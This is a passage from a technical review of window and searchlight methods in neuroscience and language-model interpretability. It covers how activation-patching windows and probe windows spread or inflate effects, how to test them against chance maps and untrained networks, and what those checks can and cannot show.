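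B(c) = sum of e(l) over all layers l in the window around c.

This is a moving sum, so it already spreads every effect over the width of the window. If only layer 15 has an effect, both maps with windows of five show it at centres 13 to 17 and at the same height. The enlargement therefore cancels out, and the ratio of the peaks is exactly 1.

The ratio instead measures non-additivity, which is how far the joint effect of several layers differs from the sum of their separate effects. The searchlight theorem predicts which centres an informative unit marks, but it does not predict this difference. The following cases, all with windows of five layers, show that non-additivity and the set of marked centres can vary independently.

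| Recovery of the answer | Summed peak | Window peak | Ratio | Centres with any effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15 alone: 10% | 10% | 10% | 1 | 13 to 17 |
| Layers 15 and 16: 10% each, 20% together | 20% | 20% | 1 | 13 to 18 |
| Layers 15 and 16: 10% each, 35% together | 20% | 35% | 1.75 | 13 to 18 |
| Layers 15 and 16: 10% each, 10% together | 20% | 10% | 0.5 | 13 to 18 |

The last three maps are equally wide, although their ratios range from 0.5 to 1.75. Zhang and Nanda compared the heights of the peaks. To measure the spread, a researcher would have to count the centres above a fixed threshold at each window size.

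Their finding is still informative about sharpness. Away from the ends of the model, a moving sum over w layers multiplies the average height of a map by w and its peak by at most w, so summing cannot raise the peak relative to the average. If a window map is sharper than the single-layer map, joint effects must be the cause.

Superset informativeness is also less certain for patching than for an ideal classifier, which can ignore unhelpful layers. A patch restores every layer in the window at full strength, including any that lower the score of the correct answer. In GPT-2 small, for example, two attention heads lower the score of the correct name in a task about who received an object. Adding a layer to a window can therefore reduce recovery, however much data the researcher has. On average, though, wider windows recover more. Hase and colleagues found that tracing effects grew with the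 number of restored layers.

### Why layers restored together recover more

Zhang and Nanda offer two explanations for the high ratios. One is that restoring a window of layers blocks corrupted information. If a researcher restores only layer 12, the MLP in layer 13 still reads a noisy residual stream and may write something that undoes the repair. Restoring both layers prevents this. The other is that several layers may together perform a step, such as a large boost to the correct token, that none can perform alone. The window map can look the same whether one layer produces the whole effect while the others only keep it from being undone, or the effect depends on the whole group.

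*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), which traces how a model compares numbers, addresses the first problem. It restores individual attention heads in layer 14 together with the residual stream after layer 13, because restoring a single head has almost no effect when the stream around it is corrupted. It also plots the effect of restoring that stream alone, so readers can see how much each head adds, which an ordinary window map doesn't show.

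Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, provide a more general account. For small changes δ to the activations of several components, the joint effect is approximately

sum of the separate effects + sum over all pairs i, j of δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ,

where Hᵢⱼ describes how a change in component j alters the influence of component i on the output. Zhang and Wang also found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched component itself, and almost uncorrelated with it. This suggests that non-additivity depends heavily on what later layers do with the patched activations, so it isn't a property of the window alone.

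The GPT-2 XL ratios provide a rough check on the pair terms. A window of 3 layers contains 3 pairs, a window of 5 contains 10, and a window of 10 contains 45. If every layer had the same effect and every pair the same interaction, a ratio of 1.40 for three layers would imply 1.80 for five and 2.80 for ten. The measured values are 1.75 and 1.59, so pairwise interactions fit the increase from three layers to five but greatly overestimate the ratio for ten.

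One reason may be that the ten layers do not all interact. Another is that probability cannot exceed 100%. Suppose the right answer starts at 1% and each restored layer adds 1 to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). One layer raises the probability to 2.7%, three to 17%, five to 60% and ten to 99.6%. The layers do not interact on the log-odds scale, but the ratios computed from probabilities are 3.2 for three layers, 7.1 for five and 5.9 for ten, so they rise and then fall as the measured ratios do. This limit on probability cannot be the whole explanation, since Zhang and Nanda typically found a gap with other measures too.

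Newer models also show strong interactions. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates that, for the simplest type of connection, patching one site at a time misses 30.0% of the dimensions of a cubic model with two sites and 71.4% with five. Counting terms gives the same figures. A cubic polynomial in x and y has ten terms, and three of them (xy, x²y and xy²) contain both variables, so changing one variable at a time cannot isolate them. With five variables, 40 of the 56 terms contain more than one variable.

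The paper then reports tests on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. In 171 of 185 runs, the predicted interaction was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when both sites were patched together. This is a good reason to study interactions with joint patches, but it doesn't make the centre of a window a better estimate of where they occur.

A large joint effect can occur without interaction. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) studies Pythia-1B on prompts whose worked examples carry misleading labels. Restoring the attention output of a single layer recovered 47.8% of the normal behaviour at layer 7, 42.4% at layer 11, 25.9% at layer 10, and under 11% at each of the other 13 layers. Four attention heads from these three layers together recovered 87.6%, and eight recovered more than 100%, which the paper calls super-additive. But the three single-layer effects add up to 116%, so simple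 addition could exceed 100% too. To show super-additivity, the eight heads' joint effect would have to exceed the sum of their separate effects.

### Whether the peak shows where to edit

Meng and colleagues checked their maps by changing facts in the model. Their editing method, ROME, alters the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject and generalized best to reworded prompts at layer 18, in line with the tracing results. This comparison used averages over many facts.

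Hase and colleagues compared tracing effects with editing results for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model, using windows of five layers. They then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, editing nine layers in turn, and scored how far the probability of the false answer rose towards 1. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in this score, the tracing effect explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual place to edit GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to change, with a correlation of −0.13.

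ROME's high success rate makes this test less demanding than it looks. Its average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But the result also held for methods with lower scores. Across four editing methods and five editing tasks, tracing explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variance in the score. That maximum came from a task that adds noise to the subject, as tracing does.

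The window doesn't seem to cause the mismatch. Two of the methods edited five layers at once, so they could edit exactly the layers that tracing had restored, but the agreement did not improve. Tracing with ten-layer windows gave nearly identical results.

Window size did change the maps. With windows of ten layers, the peaks for many facts clustered at layers 5 and 24. With smaller windows, these clusters moved towards layers 1 and 28. Hase and colleagues attribute this mainly to clipping. A window centred on layer 1 extends past the start of the model, so it restores only about half as many layers as one centred on layer 5. A fact that depends on the first few layers can therefore appear to peak at layer 5, because that is the first centre with a full window.

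Clipping and spread also affect one of their follow-up tests, which checked whether tracing predicts editing better for facts stored in only a few layers. They selected 74 facts for which at most three layers besides the peak had an effect of at least half the maximum. The result was the same, with tracing adding 0.2% to the explained variance. But with windows of five, a single working layer in the middle of the model has an equal effect at five centres, the peak and four others, so the filter would reject the most concentrated fact possible. It would accept a pair of adjacent layers that work only jointly, because only four windows contain both, or a single layer near either end, where clipping reduces the number of centres affected. Repeating the test with single-layer patches would avoid this problem.

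Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing finds where a model carries information as it processes a prompt, while editing finds where a change to the weights can override that information. *Weight Patching* (2026) similarly distinguishes the places where information takes effect from the parameters it comes from.

In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) found a comparable mismatch in newer models without using a tracing window. They restored one layer at a time in models that had failed on text with typos and similar errors. Recovery peaked in layers 1 to 8 of Phi-3.5 and at layer 1 of Llama-3-8B. They then trained small adapters (sets of extra weights) to repair the damage. On maths problems, adapters in the layers the diagnostics had flagged did the most harm, apparently because they disrupted every later layer. How well editing works is therefore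 a poor test of whether a map has the right borders, and a failed edit doesn't show that the window distorted them.

### Later tests of window width

Some newer experiments get results by patching one layer at a time. With ordinary noise and windows of ten layers, *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) found no effective layers in a model that reads images and text. With a different tracing method, it found effective early MLP layers using windows of one layer. When a single-layer map is weak, the solution may therefore be a better corruption instead of a wider window.

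Broad stretches can also appear in maps of single hidden states. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) traced a fact about Seattle in the 36-layer Pythia-12B and found effects spread over groups of layers. Across this map and earlier ones of models with 28 to 48 layers, the width of the groups grew roughly in proportion to depth. A fixed-size window would have added the same number of layers in every model, so it cannot explain this pattern. The evidence is thin because the five smaller Pythia models in the experiment did not know the fact.

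When patching one layer at a time shows no effect, the process may be distributed across layers, or it may be local and the test missed it. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) found no single layer that restored the correct answer, and notes that patching several consecutive layers would help to tell these two cases apart.

Windows can also extend over the tokens of an image. Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, changed the height of one bar in a chart and then restored activations from the original chart. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, restoring the image tokens around the changed top of the bar recovered 78% of the model's original preference between the two answers, while restoring the unchanged body of the bar recovered 33%. Enlarging each selected token to a 3-by-3 block raised these figures to 91% and 42%. Some of the larger blocks around the body probably reached the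 changed top, which would make the body look more important than it is. Niu and colleagues use the larger blocks only as a robustness check, not to estimate the smallest region that matters.

*CRAFT* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) contains the most systematic recent comparison of widths. It studies medical models that abandon a correct reading of an image when a sentence in the prompt contradicts it. At each layer, the researchers replaced the activations of several tokens near the answer with those from a run without the misleading sentence, and measured how much this reduced the misleading sentence's influence. They tried six patch sizes in six models and scored each layer-by-layer curve by how closely it agreed with a consensus curve, where 1 is perfect agreement.

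| Tokens patched | Agreement, lowest to highest of six models |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92 to 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.92 to 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.995 to 0.999 |
| 16 | 0.92 to 0.98 |
| 32 | 0.82 to 0.90 |
| All | 0.70 to 0.86 |

Zhu and colleagues chose eight tokens because its results agreed closely with the consensus. But the consensus at each layer is the median over the five limited sizes, and eight is the middle size, so the median is automatically the eight-token value wherever the result rises or falls steadily with the number of tokens. The agreement scores are therefore weak evidence that eight is the right width, though they do show that the map changes with the width of the patch.

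The curves were also much smoother at 32 tokens and above, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to "over-patching" rather than better localization. In the extreme case, a researcher replaces the residual stream at every token after some layer with its values from the clean run. If the two prompts have the same length, all later computation is then identical to the clean run, so recovery is complete whichever layer the researcher chooses, and the map is flat. A searchlight as large as the brain would give an equally uninformative map.

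In this experiment the researchers move the patch from layer to layer but keep it next to the answer, so they don't get a searchlight map over tokens. The number of tokens the patch covers can still shift the map over layers. Niu and colleagues found that restoring the chart's legend worked best in early layers, restoring the words in the prompt that named the data series worked in middle layers, and restoring the last token worked in later ones. A patch that extends further back from the answer can therefore restore information before it reaches the answer, so the range of layers marked on the map can begin earlier even though each patch covers only one layer.

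## What the maps show when the signal is absent

To interpret a brain map or a probe map, it helps to know what it looks like when there is nothing to find. "Nothing to find" can mean three things:

- No joint pattern exists, but single units are informative.
- The labels have nothing to do with the data.
- The network is untrained, so it has learned nothing about the label.

The maps look very different in these cases, and it is easy to mistake a warning about one for a warning about another.

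### Single informative units without a joint pattern

Viswanathan and colleagues write in their abstract that informative searchlights multiply with the radius "even in the complete absence of any multivariate response patterns". This means only that no joint pattern is needed, not that pure noise would fill a searchlight map. Theorem 7, the one-voxel simulation and the estimate of how few voxels could mark a whole brain as informative all assume that some voxels or groups are informative. They also suggest that chance alone could mark a whole brain, but the labels would then be unrelated to the data, a case the proof does not cover.

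### Labels unrelated to the data

Suppose that a researcher shuffles the labels, so that no unit is informative. Each window gets a test on held-out data. The test is valid at level a if a window passes with probability a when the labels are unrelated to the data. On a map with V centres,

expected share marked = (1/V) × sum over all centres of P(window passes) = (1/V) × V × a = a.

When there is no signal, a test at the 5% level marks 5% of the map on average, whatever the radius. This holds even when the windows overlap, because the expected number of marked positions is the sum of each position's chance of being marked.

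Overlap does change how the false marks are arranged. Neighbouring windows share most of their noise, so if one passes by luck, the next one probably scores high too. The example below uses a line of 1,000 units, each with a random score from a normal distribution. A window adds up its 2r + 1 scores and passes if the total is in the top 5% of totals expected from noise. Neighbouring windows share all but one of their units, so their totals have a correlation of 2r/(2r + 1). Ignoring the ends of the line, the map looks like this on average.

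| Radius | Centres marked | Separate runs of marks | Length of a run | Standard deviation of the number marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 48 | 1.05 | 7 |
| 2 | 50 | 25 | 2.0 | 12 |
| 5 | 50 | 17 | 2.9 | 17 |

The wider windows produce fewer but longer runs of marks, and the number of marks varies more between datasets. A researcher who looks at only one map could easily mistake a long run for a real region.

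On a short line of layers, a noise map often has either no marks or several. A 5% test marks an average of 1.6 layers in a 32-layer model when there is no signal. At r = 0, with independent noise in each layer, 81% of noise maps have at least one mark. At r = 5, at most 59% do, but those maps average at least 2.7 marks. Marks in maps of the residual stream would clump even at r = 0, because neighbouring layers share most of their vector.

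### A rule that fills the map with noise

The share of the map marked as informative grows with the radius if a window counts as informative whenever any one of its units passes alone. If each unit has a 1% chance of passing by luck, a window of n independent units passes with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. On a grid of 3 mm voxels, the expected marked share of a pure-noise map is 7% for a 4 mm searchlight with 7 voxels, 56% for an 8 mm searchlight with 81, and 92% for a 12 mm searchlight with 257.

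Chance could mark the whole brain if superset informativeness held for lucky voxels, but with a valid test it cannot. At 8 mm, 56% of searchlights contain a lucky voxel, while only 1% of searchlights pass a test at the 1% level, so at least 98% of those containing a lucky voxel must fail. A lucky voxel raises the scores of the searchlights around it, which is one reason false marks cluster, but the noise in the other 80 voxels usually outweighs it. A brain fully marked by chance would therefore require an invalid test or an extraordinary coincidence.

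A researcher can easily apply the any-unit rule by accident. Suppose they train a separate probe on each of the 11 layers in a window and plot the best held-out accuracy, but keep the 5% threshold for a single probe. If the noise is independent across layers, this marks 43% of the centres on a noise map. Trying several probe settings in each window and plotting the best test score inflates the map in the same way.

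### Why training accuracy rises on noise

The argument for a constant share also fails if the researcher measures accuracy on the samples used for training. Suppose a probe has to fit random labels for 1,000 sentences from the 4,096 entries of one layer. A perfect fit requires

w·xᵢ = yᵢ for i = 1, …, 1,000,

where yᵢ is +1 or −1. This is 1,000 equations with 4,096 unknown weights. They have an exact solution whenever the 1,000 vectors are linearly independent, as random vectors almost always are. Training accuracy is therefore 100% even though there is nothing to learn.

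With fewer features than samples, the fit is partial. Let γ be the number of features divided by the number of samples. In a least-squares probe, the prediction for a training sample is a weighted sum of all the training labels, in which the sample's own label has an average weight of γ. The other labels add noise with a variance of about γ(1 − γ). The probe's accuracy on its own training data is therefore about

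Φ(√(γ / (1 − γ))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z. For windows over the neurons of a layer, with 1,000 sentences and random labels, this gives the following.

| Features the probe reads | Training accuracy | Expected held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 11 neurons (r = 5) | 54% | 50% |
| 101 neurons (r = 50) | 63% | 50% |
| 501 neurons (r = 250) | 84% | 50% |
| A whole layer of 4,096 entries | 100% | 50% |

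In a neuron map, training accuracy would rise at every centre as the window grew. In a layer map, it would already be 100% at every centre with r = 0, when each window contains a single layer.

The same thing happens with real data. In *Evidence against the Detectability of a Hippocampal Place Code Using Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, Nolan, Vromen and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers on 120 scans per volunteer to tell which of two virtual locations the volunteer was in. The right hippocampus alone had 3,053 voxels. When tested on the scans they were trained on, the classifiers averaged fewer than one error in 120. On held-out scans, they did no better than chance.

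Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, ran this check on language models. They trained linear probes on seven models, including Llama-3-8B, to detect concepts such as ambition and envy in short texts. Accuracy on the original test set fell to around 50% at every layer of every model when they shuffled the training labels, and also when they kept the labels but randomised the input tokens. Llama-3-8B has 4,096 entries per layer and there were about 8,300 training texts for ambition, so the formula suggests that a least-squares probe would have fitted about 84% of its own shuffled labels, an inflation that testing on held-out data removes at any window width.

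The threshold for held-out accuracy has to account for the fact that cross-validation folds have overlapping training sets, so their results are not independent. Nolan and colleagues generated pure noise with 3,053 voxels and 120 trials and found a correlation of 0.074 between the scores of the ten folds. This makes the variance of the overall accuracy two thirds higher than if the folds were independent. A researcher who calculated a 5% threshold as if each trial were a separate coin toss would mark about 10% of noise windows as containing signal. The correlation may depend on the number of voxels, in which case the share of false positives could change with the searchlight's radius.

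### Chance maps and cluster thresholds

A permutation test avoids most of these assumptions. The researcher shuffles the labels many times, repeats the whole analysis each time, and compares the real result with the shuffled ones. Stelzer, Chen and Turner (2013), in *Statistical inference and multiple testing correction in classification-based multi-voxel pattern analysis (MVPA)*, applied this to entire searchlight maps, so that the comparison takes the clumping into account. For one volunteer, the procedure is as follows:

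1. Shuffle the labels of the trials and compute a searchlight map with this one shuffled order at every centre. This is a chance map.
2. Repeat with many other shuffled orders.
3. Apply the same threshold to every map and measure the size of each cluster of marked centres.
4. Give each cluster on the real map a p-value, which is the share of chance clusters that are at least as large.

For a group, Stelzer and colleagues pick one chance map at random from each volunteer and average these maps. They repeat this many times to get group chance maps, then compare cluster sizes in the same way.

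A chance map must use the same shuffled labels at every centre. Otherwise neighbouring searchlights would share voxels but not labels, so their chance results would no longer tend to match and the chance clusters would be too small. On the line of 1,000 units, fully independent tests would produce a run of three or more marks in fewer than one map in eight. With r = 5, the average run on a noise map is nearly three marks long. A researcher who shuffled the labels separately for each window could therefore report ordinary chance runs as discoveries.

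The slides *Statistical inference and multiple testing correction in MVPA* (Stelzer, 2015) compare the permutation method with a t-test on the volunteers' accuracies followed by a standard formula for cluster sizes. Accuracies can take only a limited number of values and don't follow a normal distribution, and the formula makes assumptions about smoothness that searchlight maps don't meet. In 100 simulated group studies without any signal, one would expect 5 false clusters at a cluster threshold of 5%. The t-test method found 17 and the permutation method found 1. The permutation method was therefore safe in this simulation, and perhaps somewhat too strict.

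Chance maps protect against clusters that come from shared noise, but not against the enlargement around a real needle. Shuffling the labels removes the needle's signal, so the chance clusters do not include its halo, and in the real map the halo helps the needle pass the size threshold. If the threshold is 25 voxels and each searchlight holds 33, one informative voxel can produce a significant cluster of 33 centres. A joint pattern in two neighbouring voxels fails because only 20 searchlights contain both. Stelzer lists the loss of small patterns as a problem with cluster statistics in general, along with the computing time and the assumption that the map is equally smooth everywhere.

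Some researchers score clusters by both size and height. *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control* sums the accuracies above the threshold within each cluster and compares the result with the highest cluster score on each of 5,000 shuffled maps. Using the highest score corrects for the number of clusters, because a real cluster must exceed the largest score that chance produces anywhere in the map. But a needle with a high plateau still gets a large score, because every searchlight that contains it adds to the sum.

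### The hippocampal place code

Place cells are hippocampal neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular location. Neighbouring place cells tend to represent unrelated locations, so a voxel, which averages over many thousands of neurons, should reveal little about where someone is. Several fMRI studies nevertheless reported reading a person's location from hippocampal voxels. Nolan and colleagues tested this claim.

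Eighteen volunteers lay in a scanner while the experimenters moved them through a round virtual arena to one of two unmarked spots, using 24 different paths of equal length. All the landmarks disappeared before the movement began. The volunteers knew where they were, answering 96.4% of questions about their location correctly. A classifier using activity from the whole right hippocampus could not tell the two spots apart. It could tell navigation from rest, so the scans and classifier could detect at least some differences in brain activity.

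Nolan and colleagues then moved a searchlight with a radius of 3 voxels through the hippocampus and parahippocampal gyrus on both sides. For each shuffled set of labels, they recorded the highest accuracy in each region. In real data without a signal, about 5 of every 100 random divisions into training and test sets should beat the 95% threshold from these maxima. The four regions averaged between 2.5 and 4.1 of every 100. This test remains valid however strongly the searchlights overlap, because each shuffled maximum comes from a map with the same overlaps.

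A different analysis of the same data seemed to find a signal. Hassabis and colleagues, who reported a place code in 2009, had counted the searchlights above the chance threshold in each of two regions and asked whether the proportions differed. They used the textbook formula

standard error = √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of searchlights in the two regions and p is the overall proportion above the threshold. The formula treats every searchlight as a separate coin toss. When Nolan and colleagues applied it to their own scans, about half of the comparisons between regions were significant at the 5% level. So were about half of the comparisons between a region and itself, in which only the random division of the trials differed.

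In the real scans, the accuracies of neighbouring searchlights had correlations of 0.72 to 0.74. Searchlight overlap was the main suspected cause, but some of the correlation could have come from the voxels themselves, which share blood flow and smoothing. Nolan and colleagues therefore generated 100 datasets of noise in which every voxel was independent, and repeated the analysis. Between 55% and 63% of the comparisons were significant, so searchlight overlap alone had produced more than ten times the intended false positive rate of 5%.

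The simulation's threshold was the 95th percentile of noise, so about 5% of searchlights exceeded it on average. However, the count varied more than it would if searchlights were independent. If the counts are roughly normal, a false-positive rate of 63% for comparisons within the right hippocampus implies a true standard error about four times the textbook value. With 3,053 independent searchlights, about 153 would exceed the threshold on average, and the count would usually fall between 129 and 176. With four times the spread, it would usually fall between roughly 55 and 250.

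A very small average correlation can cause this. If c is the average correlation between the pass-or-fail results of two centres, the variance of the number of marks is

V a(1 − a) × [1 + (V − 1)c].

For V = 3,053, a c of about 0.005 is enough to quadruple the standard deviation. Most pairs of searchlights share no voxels, but each searchlight has many close neighbours, and their correlations add up. The 3,053 searchlights vary as much as about 185 independent ones would.

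For one volunteer in the original study, 118 of 4,032 hippocampal searchlights (2.9%) and 70 of 3,822 parahippocampal searchlights (1.8%) exceeded the threshold. The reported p-value for the difference was 0.002, although both proportions were below the 5% expected by chance. The difference is 3.2 standard errors by the textbook formula, but if the true standard error were 3.5 times as large, it would be only 0.9 standard errors and the p-value would be about 0.37. Nolan and colleagues report that 22 of the 32 proportions in the original comparisons were below 5%.

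When Nolan and colleagues estimated the standard error from shuffled maps instead, fewer than 5% of the comparisons in their own data were significant. This is strong evidence against the textbook formula but weaker evidence against a place code, because a scanner with finer resolution might detect one. They mention their scanner's resolution as a possible reason for the failure.

In a group analysis of the same maps, the share of voxels with low p-values was close to the constant share that theory predicts. For each searchlight, Nolan and colleagues took the lowest accuracy among the 18 volunteers and compared it with shuffled data. Without correction for multiple tests, 2.9% to 3.6% of the voxels in each region had p-values below 0.05. After correction with the maximum across searchlights, an average of 0.02 voxels or fewer per region remained significant. They chose this test because a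 t-test on accuracies can be significant when only one or two volunteers have a detectable signal. True accuracy cannot be below chance, so a signal in one person raises the group's true average above chance.

### Random labels that a probe can learn

Shuffling labels from sample to sample leaves nothing to learn. Language-model researchers have also used random labels that follow a rule. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it wherever the word appeared. If the real task is to name each word's part of speech, "dog" might be labelled a verb in every sentence. This control task has nothing to do with grammar, but a probe can still do well on new sentences by recognising words from its training data. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

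Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model that predates the widespread use of transformers. Using the first layer's vectors, a linear probe had an accuracy of 97.2% on part-of-speech tagging and 71.2% on the control task. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units had accuracies of 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered tagging accuracy by 0.1 points. The 1,000-unit probe's high tagging accuracy was therefore weak evidence of what ELMo had learned.

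The control task can also move the peak of a layer map. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0) because word identity was easier to read from the first. A window that joins both layers would give the probe the first layer's word identities and twice as many weights. The probe's control accuracy would probably be at least as high as on the first layer alone, so selectivity might fall where accuracy rises. Hewitt and Liang did not test such a window.

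*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task does not resemble language. The English word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label. The ideal probe for the task only memorises labels and guesses the most common one for any word it has not seen. The task is therefore a good test of memorisation but a doubtful baseline for properties that depend on the rest of the sentence. A probe with high selectivity might also be using some property other than the target, if that property varies with the real labels but not with the control labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore goes too far when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

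Researchers can adapt control labels to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a state from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when patched into another run. Patches from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control gives every state at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. A window map over tokens needs this kind of control whenever the label is more common at some positions than at others.

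### Probing an untrained network

Random labels do not show whether the model learned anything in training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) addresses this by applying the same probe to untrained copies of the network. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis without correction for multiple tests found voxels that appeared to respond to the people's emotions.

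The paper first creates a similar artifact in an untrained BERT, an early transformer. It runs 300 film reviews through the network, averages the vectors over each text, and tests many directions at each layer for a correlation with positive or negative sentiment. Several of the correlations are significant at the 5% level. Correcting for the number of tests would remove them, as it removed the false positives in the salmon. But a probe trained on whole layers of the same random network scores above chance on held-out texts, and correction does not remove that result.

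To test a trained network, the paper compares its score with the scores of B untrained copies. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of untrained copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1).

The test is valid for any number of untrained copies, but using few gives a coarse result. The smallest possible p-value is 1/21 (about 0.048) with 20 copies and 1/101 (about 0.0099) with 100. Dividing the 5% level by 12 to correct for testing 12 layers gives about 0.0042, which requires at least 239 copies. Comparing the highest score on the trained map with the highest score on each untrained map requires fewer copies, but it doesn't give a separate result for each layer.

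The paper describes three experiments, each with 100 random reinitialisations:

| Task | Model and data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | BERT, 1,000 film-review texts, vectors averaged over each text | Every trained layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was distinguishable from the untrained copies |
| Parts of speech | BERT, 500 sentences, one vector per token | Only the middle layers were significantly better than the untrained copies |
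| Latitude and longitude | Pythia-160m, vectors averaged over each place name | The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and the final trained layers were clearly better than random layers |

In the third experiment, the researchers randomised only the transformer blocks and kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe can predict, fell from about 0.45 at the embeddings to about 0.38 after the last random block. The trained model's later layers did better than the random ones by about 25 standard deviations of the random scores. So the model builds some knowledge of geography in its layers, but a large part of what a probe can read is already in the embeddings.

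The sentiment result is more surprising, though a lack of data may partly explain it. Each probe fit 768 weights to 900 training texts, so its estimates were noisy. The trained model's advantage grew steadily in the later layers, and a larger dataset might have made it significant. Still, the result shows that above-chance accuracy is very weak evidence that BERT has computed sentiment.

#### Why random weights still carry the label

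An untrained network assigns each token a random vector, but it assigns the same vector every time the token appears. Averaging the vectors of a text therefore gives a scrambled list of its words. If e(x) is the vector of token x and a text has T tokens, the average is

h = (1/T) × sum of e(xₜ) over all tokens in the text.

Suppose a probe uses the weights w = e("great") − e("awful"). Random vectors with 768 entries are nearly orthogonal, with cosines typically about 0.04 in magnitude, so the probe's output w·h is roughly proportional to the count of "great" minus the count of "awful". A probe trained on labelled texts can learn many such words at once. The random layers that follow add other vectors to the residual stream but do not erase the word embeddings.

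Abdelwahab and colleagues averaged the trained embeddings of Llama-3-8B, the vectors before its first layer, and a probe detected ambition from the average with 87% accuracy. No layer had yet combined the words. The last token's embedding gave close to 50%, because it represents only that token. The same probes had fallen to chance when the labels were shuffled. That control showed that the vectors predict the label, but it could not show that the model's layers were responsible.

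Averages were less useful in longer texts. Abdelwahab and colleagues tested probes on 32-sentence stories in which only two sentences expressed the concept. The last token's vector tracked when the concept appeared and disappeared, but the running average of all vectors did not. So although a list of words is enough to classify a short text, the model's computation helps locate a concept in a long one.

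A layer that fails the comparison with untrained networks may still contain the information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point about parts of speech, which remain readable in the layers that fail, though without a clear advantage over random weights. The paper recommends choosing the null model to fit the question. Reinitialising one block tests whether that block matters, while a partly trained copy of the model shows what it had learned by that point.

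Another of its suggestions, rotating the vectors at random, does not work for maps of whole layers. If R is the rotation, a linear probe can replace w with Rw and get the same output, since (Rw)·(Rx) = w·x. The probe would therefore always score the same on the rotated network as on the original, and p would be 1. Rotation can be informative for a window over neurons, because it spreads the signal of one neuron across all of them.

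### What a window map of an untrained network would look like

The experiments with untrained networks probed one layer at a time, so what follows is an inference from their results and the counting rules. The clearest case is the map of place coordinates. In the version of Pythia-160m with random blocks, R² fell from 0.45 at the embeddings (layer 0) to 0.38 at layer 12, the last layer. Suppose that the decline was linear and that joining layers neither helps nor hurts, so each window scores as high as its best layer.

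| Radius | Centres marked at a threshold of 0.30 | Centres marked at a threshold of 0.42 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 12 (13 centres) | 0 to 5 (6 centres) |
| 2 | 0 to 12 (13 centres) | 0 to 7 (8 centres) |
| 5 | 0 to 12 (13 centres) | 0 to 10 (11 centres) |

At the lower threshold, the map is full at every radius. At the higher one, it looks like the map of a concept that the model handles in its early layers and gradually discards, even though the blocks have learned nothing, and the range grows with the window. With shuffled labels, a valid test would mark about 5% of the same centres at every radius. The difference arises because the embeddings contain information about places, and the windows enlarge that signal.

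In a map over tokens, an untrained left-to-right model would probably produce a marked stretch with a long, faint tail. Suppose only token 8 reveals the label. Random attention weights tend to be fairly even, so each later position receives a small share of token 8's vector, and the share shrinks as the text gets longer. With a window of radius 2, the marked stretch would again begin at position 6. The length of the tail would depend on the threshold and the amount of data used to train the probe.

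A map over the neurons of a random layer could be blank at one radius and full at another. Each neuron takes a random weighted sum of the stream, so the label would be spread thinly across all of them. If each neuron's signal were as weak as each voxel's in the earlier example where every voxel carries some information, then at a threshold of 60% the map would again be blank with 7 neurons per window (r = 3) and full with 81 (r = 40). The label would be readable from the larger windows, but the signal would come from the input and the random mixing.

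A researcher can remove the embeddings' contribution by comparing each window with the same window in many copies of the model with random blocks. The copies must go through the same procedure, including the radius, number of sentences and probe settings, so that any gain from joining layers appears in both the model and the copies. If the trained blocks had added nothing, a 5% test would then mark about 5% of the centres. But if layer 8 alone had learned something that its output carried and no later layer used, a map of layer outputs with r = 2 would still mark centres 6 to 10, because all five windows include layer 8 and the copies lack its signal.

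## How to test whether a window map locates anything

A window map can score above both its chance maps and the maps from untrained copies of the model and still mislead about where the signal is. Suppose a researcher probes the layer outputs of a 32-layer model for grammatical number. With a radius of 5, the map marks 11 centres, layers 7 to 17. Layer 12 alone could have produced all 11 marks, or all 11 layers could carry the label.

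Five checks can help separate these cases, and they need only the stored activations and more probe training. No published study appears to have run all five on a transformer, so the expected results come from the counting rules.

### Repeat the map at several radii

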